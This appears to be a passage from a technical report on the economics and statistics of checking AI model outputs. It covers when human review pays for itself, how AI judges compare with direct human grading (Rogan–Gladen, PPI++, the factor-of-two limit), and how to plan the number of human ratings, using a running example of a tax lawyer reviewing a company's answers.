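Formal proof is the strictest reference. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. As Subramanian explains in *Lean* (2026), a small trusted program called the kernel does the checking, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But the kernel can't check whether the statement being proved means what people intended.

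The Erdős study by Feng and colleagues includes such a case, although the proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean. Problem 75 in the database asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. Aletheia correctly proved that it does, using a theorem published in 2020. Outside experts then pointed out that this wasn't the intended problem. The database had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

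A Lean proof of the same statement would have passed the kernel and still missed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that an expert must still judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended question. But Lean would have rejected an invalid step that another of the team's models made when trying to prove a stronger version of the problem. The mathematicians repaired that step by adding an assumption.

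The tax lawyer can make a similar mistake if she passes an answer that states the law correctly but doesn't address what the customer asked. She should read the customer's question first and record separately whether the answer is correct and whether it addresses the question.

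## What checks cost and when they pay

So far the lawyer has had time for 300 checks, and the company has had to decide how to use them. Whether it should pay for more or fewer checks depends on what each one costs and what the company gains from it. A check that removes a bad answer prevents a loss. A check made to measure the evaluator is worth paying for only if the result could affect a decision and no cheaper method is as precise.

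### Checking to remove bad answers

Suppose a check costs $30, and a bad answer that reaches a customer causes an average loss of $200. If a share f of a group of answers is bad, checking one of them prevents an average loss of f × $200. The check pays if

f × 200 > 30, so f > 30/200 = 15%

Every check in the group has the same average gain, so the company should check the whole group or none of it. The statistician W. Edwards Deming set out this all-or-none rule for factories in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). The table applies the rule to the company's high-scoring and low-scoring accepted answers.

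| Group | Share bad | Cost of checking all | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 low-scoring answers | 30% | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 5,000 high-scoring answers | 6% | $150,000 | $60,000 | −$90,000 |
| All 6,000 together | 10% | $180,000 | $120,000 | −$60,000 |

Without scores, the company would see only the last row and check nothing. The scores let it gain $30,000 by having someone read all the low-scoring answers, and the lawyer's 300 checks would bring in $9,000 of that. The company could pay another reviewer up to $60 for each of the other 700 checks without losing money.

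Deming's version also includes the cost of replacing a bad part. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) shows that this cost cancels out, because the factory has to replace the part whether it finds the fault early or late. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the tests wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking would pay if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes, and 0.1% did, so the store should have checked every transaction.

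The rule assumes a bad part always makes the finished product fail a later test. Nobody tests a tax answer this way, so the company has to estimate the $200, including losses that customers never trace to the answer. The rule also assumes a check always finds the fault. If the lawyer misses a fifth of bad answers, each check prevents less loss and the threshold rises to 30 / (0.8 × 200), or about 19%.

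According to Baudin (2017), Deming denounced acceptance sampling as a waste of money. His criticism has merit when quality is stable. If each answer independently has a 6% chance of being bad, a sample with unusually many bad answers doesn't mean that the rest of the list is worse than usual, so rejecting the list would be a response to bad luck. Acceptance sampling is useful when quality varies between lists, for example if most have 2% bad answers but an occasional one has 30%.

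### Why an unchecked group still needs a sample

The company shouldn't pay to check all 5,000 high-scoring answers, but this depends on the 6% figure being accurate and not changing. If the share rose to 20%, checking all the answers would gain the company $50,000. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

A random sample of 100 high-scoring answers costs $3,000. At a 6% error rate, it prevents about $1,200 of losses, for a net cost of $1,800. If the lawyer finds six bad answers, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 11.5%. That is below the 15% threshold, so the company can leave the rest of the group unchecked without paying for a more precise estimate.

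Suppose the company would have the whole group checked if more than 15 of the 100 sampled outputs were bad. If 20% of the group were bad, the sample would lead to a full check about 87% of the time. The sample is then worth its net cost if the company thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the bad share has risen to 20%. After a new model or a change to the evaluator, the chance could easily be higher.

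Baudin describes a similar practice in manufacturing, where a firm accepts shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection but checks every item from new or doubtful ones until their quality improves.

### Measuring with a judge or with direct review

Suppose the company only wants to know what share of its model's answers are good. It could use direct review, in which the lawyer grades a random sample of the answers. Or it could use a smaller set of her grades to correct an AI judge's pass rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

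Choi and colleagues compare the two by dividing the number of human grades that direct review needs by the number needed to calibrate the judge, for the same precision. In this report's notation, where t is the base rate, s the sensitivity and a the false-positive rate, their label-efficiency ratio is

t(1 − t)(s − a)² / K², where K = t√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − t)√(a(1 − a))

The judge reduces the number of human grades needed if the ratio is above 1. For the company's evaluator, the ratio is 1.3, so 232 human grades are as useful as 300 in direct review.

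This treats the judge's verdicts as free. If the company has to pay for them, the judge saves money only when a human grade costs more than a break-even price. With P as the pass rate, that price is

price of one verdict × P(1 − P) / [(s − a)√(t(1 − t)) − K]²

For the company, using the evaluator saves money if a human grade costs more than about 121 times as much as a verdict, or about $6 when a verdict costs five cents. If a lawyer charges $30 per grade, the cheapest combination is about 246 grades and 9,100 verdicts, which costs $7,840 instead of $9,000 for grades alone. The choice between the two methods doesn't depend on how precise the estimate has to be, because greater precision raises both costs in the same proportion. If the company runs the evaluator on every answer anyway, the verdicts cost nothing extra and only the label-efficiency ratio matters.

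Choi and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of judge and model. The ratio was above 1 for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was only 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many human grades as direct review.

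At October 2026 prices, the six successful pairs had break-even prices of about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 per human grade. A lawyer at $30 per grade costs more than all of these, so the price of running the judge wouldn't rule out any of the six. If the company could use online workers at 50 cents per grade, only the two pairs with the lowest break-even prices would save money. For the 50 unsuccessful pairs, the judge wouldn't be worthwhile by this method at any price of human review.

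The ratio also assumes that the calibration set has the best mix of good and bad answers, and it leaves out the cost of finding those answers. This hardly matters for the company's evaluator, since a random sample of about 233 answers would be as precise as an ideal set of 232. But suppose a lenient judge accepts 99% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, and 80% of all answers are good. The ideal calibration set would then be 55% bad answers, while a random sample would be only 20% bad and have to be 77% larger for the same precision.

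Lee and colleagues found a similar result for open-ended responses. With random calibration samples, none of seven judges beat human-only evaluation on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6, one of the stronger ones, came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time to help, and at 85% it helps only if about half of the outputs are good. At 95% accuracy, it helps if between about 6% and 94% of the outputs are good.

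### A judge with a low ratio can still help

Rogan–Gladen uses the lawyer's grades only to measure the errors of the company's evaluator. PPI++, described earlier, also uses them as direct evidence of how many answers are good. The table shows how many direct-review grades one of the lawyer's grades is worth under each method, assuming unlimited verdicts from the evaluator.

| Base rate | Agreement with the lawyer | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ with the best weight |
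|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 88% | 1.30 | 2.29 |
| 20% | 86% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 85% | 0.04 | 1.04 |

At a base rate of 90%, the company would be better off without the judge if it used Rogan–Gladen, but with PPI++ the same judge cuts the number of grades needed by a third. The PPI++ figure is always about one more than the Rogan–Gladen figure, because PPI++ uses each grade twice, as direct review and as calibration.

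*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that PPI++ with the best weight is never less precise than direct review. But the company has to estimate the weight, and with few grades the error in that estimate can cancel a small gain in precision.

The same arithmetic limits how much human grading Choi and colleagues' judges could save, even with a better method. For 50 of the 56 MMLU-Pro pairs, the ratio is 1 or less, so pass-or-fail verdicts could reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, the reduction could be at most 20%.

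### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues explain why AI judges rarely save much human grading. They prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. In a favourable case, it rejects all 100 bad answers and also 100 good ones. Every accepted answer is then good, but only half of the rejected answers are bad, so the company still needs human grades to measure the share of good answers. Each human grade is worth 1.8 grades in direct review. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything. It is still right on 900 answers, but its verdicts don't help identify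 the bad ones, so each human grade is worth only one grade in direct review.

The exact condition is that the judge agrees with the trusted reference on at least half of the outputs, but on no more of them than the model gets right. This compares their abilities fairly only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The proof also requires pass-or-fail verdicts, a random sample of human grades, and a fresh estimate of the judge's errors for each model. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, the same limit applies to PPI++, provided the probabilities meet a similar condition on accuracy.

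A more accurate judge raises the limit in proportion. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human grade can be worth up to four. At a base rate of 60%, the company's evaluator agrees with the lawyer on 88% of answers, well above the model's accuracy of 60%, and each human grade is worth 2.29. When the base rate is 90%, the evaluator agrees on 89.5% of answers, slightly below the model's accuracy, and each grade is worth 1.54.

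In Dorner and colleagues' tests with pass-or-fail verdicts, the value of a grade stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer raised the value, but only to slightly above two when that model judged one about five percentage points less accurate.

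The limit matters most for new frontier models, because the newest model is often better than any judge available to evaluate it. In that case, an evaluator who needs 1,000 expert grades without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. The limit also applies to human graders, so if the majority vote of online workers is less accurate than the model, it can replace at most half of the expert grades.

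There are important exceptions. Checking an output can be much easier than producing it, as when a computer verifies a formal proof, and a judge trained for one task may be better at it than a stronger general model. Companies also use many small, cheap models, which a frontier model can judge accurately. Choosing which outputs people grade can help too. But when Dorner and colleagues added a judge to stratified sampling, it rarely cut the number of human grades needed by more than half.

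### Choosing when to buy the expensive rating

The company can choose the number of human grades and the number of verdicts together. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) consider a cheap rater that scores every output and an expensive rater that also scores some of them. They work out which combination gives the most precise estimate for a given budget.

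In their simplest policy, every output has the same chance of getting an expensive rating. Let V be the variance of the expensive ratings, M the cheap rater's mean squared error, and r the cheap rating's price divided by the expensive one's. The best chance is

√(r × M / (V − M))

If M is at least V/(1 + r), the cheap ratings aren't worth using and the policy buys the expensive rating every time.

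For the company, V is 0.24 and M is 0.12, the share of verdicts on which the evaluator and the lawyer disagree. If each verdict costs five cents and each of the lawyer's grades costs $30, the lawyer should read about 4% of the answers. To match the precision of 300 direct checks, which would cost $9,000, the company needs about 3,820 verdicts and 156 grades, which cost $4,875 in total. If each verdict cost $3, perhaps because the evaluator ran long searches, the lawyer should read 32% of the answers and the total would be about $7,800.

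Like active statistical inference, the item-by-item policy buys expensive ratings more often where the cheap rater is more likely to be wrong. If the expected error is above a calculated limit, the policy always buys the expensive rating. Below the limit, the chance for an item is

√(u × (r + h) / (V − m))

Here u is the expected squared error for that item, h is the share of items above the limit, and m is the part of the overall mean squared error that comes from items below it. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the limit by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest cost for a given precision.

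Suppose the company wants to estimate the false acceptance share, and predicts a 6% chance of error for each high-scoring accepted answer and 30% for each low-scoring one. As an earlier section explained, low-scoring answers should then be about 1.9 times as likely to be reviewed as high-scoring ones. Under its policy, the company reviews low-scoring answers at a rate of 21% and high-scoring ones at 11%. This saves only about 14% compared with direct random review, because the scores explain little of the variation in which accepted answers are bad.

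The savings can be larger when the cheap rater is good. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the item-by-item policy needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required. On a subset of only the easiest and hardest comparisons, it needed about 50%. But the "expensive" rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash evaluations, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict them. A small model may predict another model's preferences better than it predicts a lawyer's judgment.

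Those results also relied on settings learned from comparisons between other models. When the team bought expensive ratings for the first 200 examples to learn the settings, the improvement was smaller. On a question-answering dataset with human grades, the item-by-item policy was only slightly better than giving every output the same chance. A policy given the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, so much of the lost saving comes from poor estimates of uncertainty. The simplest policy improved on expensive ratings alone in all of the team's experiments, so it is a good choice when the company can't reliably predict the evaluator's errors.

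### Planning the number of human ratings

A company often has a fixed set of outputs that a judge has already scored, and needs to know how many of them people should rate. Kim starts from n*, the number of ratings that a study using only people would need. If the judge scores N outputs and its scores explain a share R² of the variation in people's ratings, the number of human ratings needed is

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

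In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge. It needs about 92 if the judge scores 400 outputs, and 65 if the judge scores 2,000. As the number of judged outputs grows, the number of human ratings needed falls toward a minimum of n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The company's evaluator has an R² of about 0.56. To match 300 direct checks, the company therefore needs 158 human grades if the evaluator judges 1,000 answers and 134 if it judges 10,000. The company needs at least 131 human grades however many answers the evaluator judges. If a judge is no more accurate than the model, the factor-of-two limit means that its R² is at most 0.5, so the company would need at least 150 human grades.

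R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and a pilot that overestimates it leads to a study that is too small. If the pilot estimated the evaluator's R² at 0.70, the company would plan only 92 grades for its 10,000 answers. With the true R² of 0.56, the result would be as precise as one from about 208 direct checks instead of 300, and the 95% margin of error would be 6.7 points instead of 5.5. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R², or calculating the sample size for a range of values.

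People can also rate more outputs from groups in which the judge is less reliable. Kim finds that this helps noticeably only when reliability varies a lot between groups. It reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in another, but by barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

A pilot of 200 grades, like the one in Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments, would exceed the 156 grades that the company needs for its whole measurement. The company can include the pilot grades in its final estimate, but for a one-off measurement, direct review may still be simpler and require fewer grades. Calibration is more likely to be worthwhile when a company repeats the same measurement many times and only has to add to the grades it already has.

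Reviewers also need instructions, training and someone to organise their work. Suppose the company pays a one-off cost of $5,000 for this. The 15% threshold doesn't change, because each check still costs the same. But the company gains an average of $30 from each check of a low-scoring answer, so it has to make 167 of these checks to recover the $5,000. If it makes 300, its total gain is $4,000 instead of $9,000.

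Some of these costs recur with each new group of reviewers. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, used expert reviewers. It notes that different experts would give different numbers, and that the organisers lose access to the original experts over time. Adding a newer model to the comparison could therefore mean repeating the whole study.

If two lawyers read every low-scoring answer and a third settles their disagreements, review costs more than $60 per answer and the threshold rises above 30%. Checking the low-scoring group would then cost more than it saves, even though it is worth the money with one lawyer. The extra lawyers may still be worth hiring for a small random sample, where one lawyer's mistakes could distort the estimate.

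Delay can be expensive too. If the company holds back every low-scoring answer until the lawyer has read it, and each delay costs $10 in lost business, the threshold rises from 15% to 20%. Sending answers immediately and checking them later avoids the delay, but a correction may come after the customer has acted. If late corrections prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises from 15% to 30%, and checking the low-scoring answers only breaks even.

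An average loss can hide a few very serious errors. Suppose six of the company's 600 bad answers cost $10,000 each and the other 594 cost about $101 each. The average is still $200. Suppose also that all six are among 180 answers about trusts, nine of which are bad. The error share for trusts is then 5%, below the 15% threshold, but checking all 180 would cost $5,400 and prevent about $60,300 of losses. The average loss from a bad trust answer is about $6,700, so the right threshold for that group is 0.45%. The company should estimate the loss separately for groups where mistakes could be unusually harmful.

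If it can't tell where the six are, checking a random answer prevents only $10 of these serious losses on average. By the all-or-none rule, that isn't enough to justify reading everything. But the rule gives one loss of $1 million the same weight as 5,000 losses of $200. A company that could survive the small losses but not the large one has good reason to pay for more checks than the rule justifies.

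The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the $200 covers only the company's refunds and lost business, and each bad answer costs the customer another $400 in penalties. If both losses count, the threshold falls to 5%. Checking all 5,000 high-scoring answers would prevent $180,000 of losses for $150,000, but the company would spend $90,000 more than it saved. It would have little financial reason to make those checks unless customers could recover their losses from it or a regulator required them.
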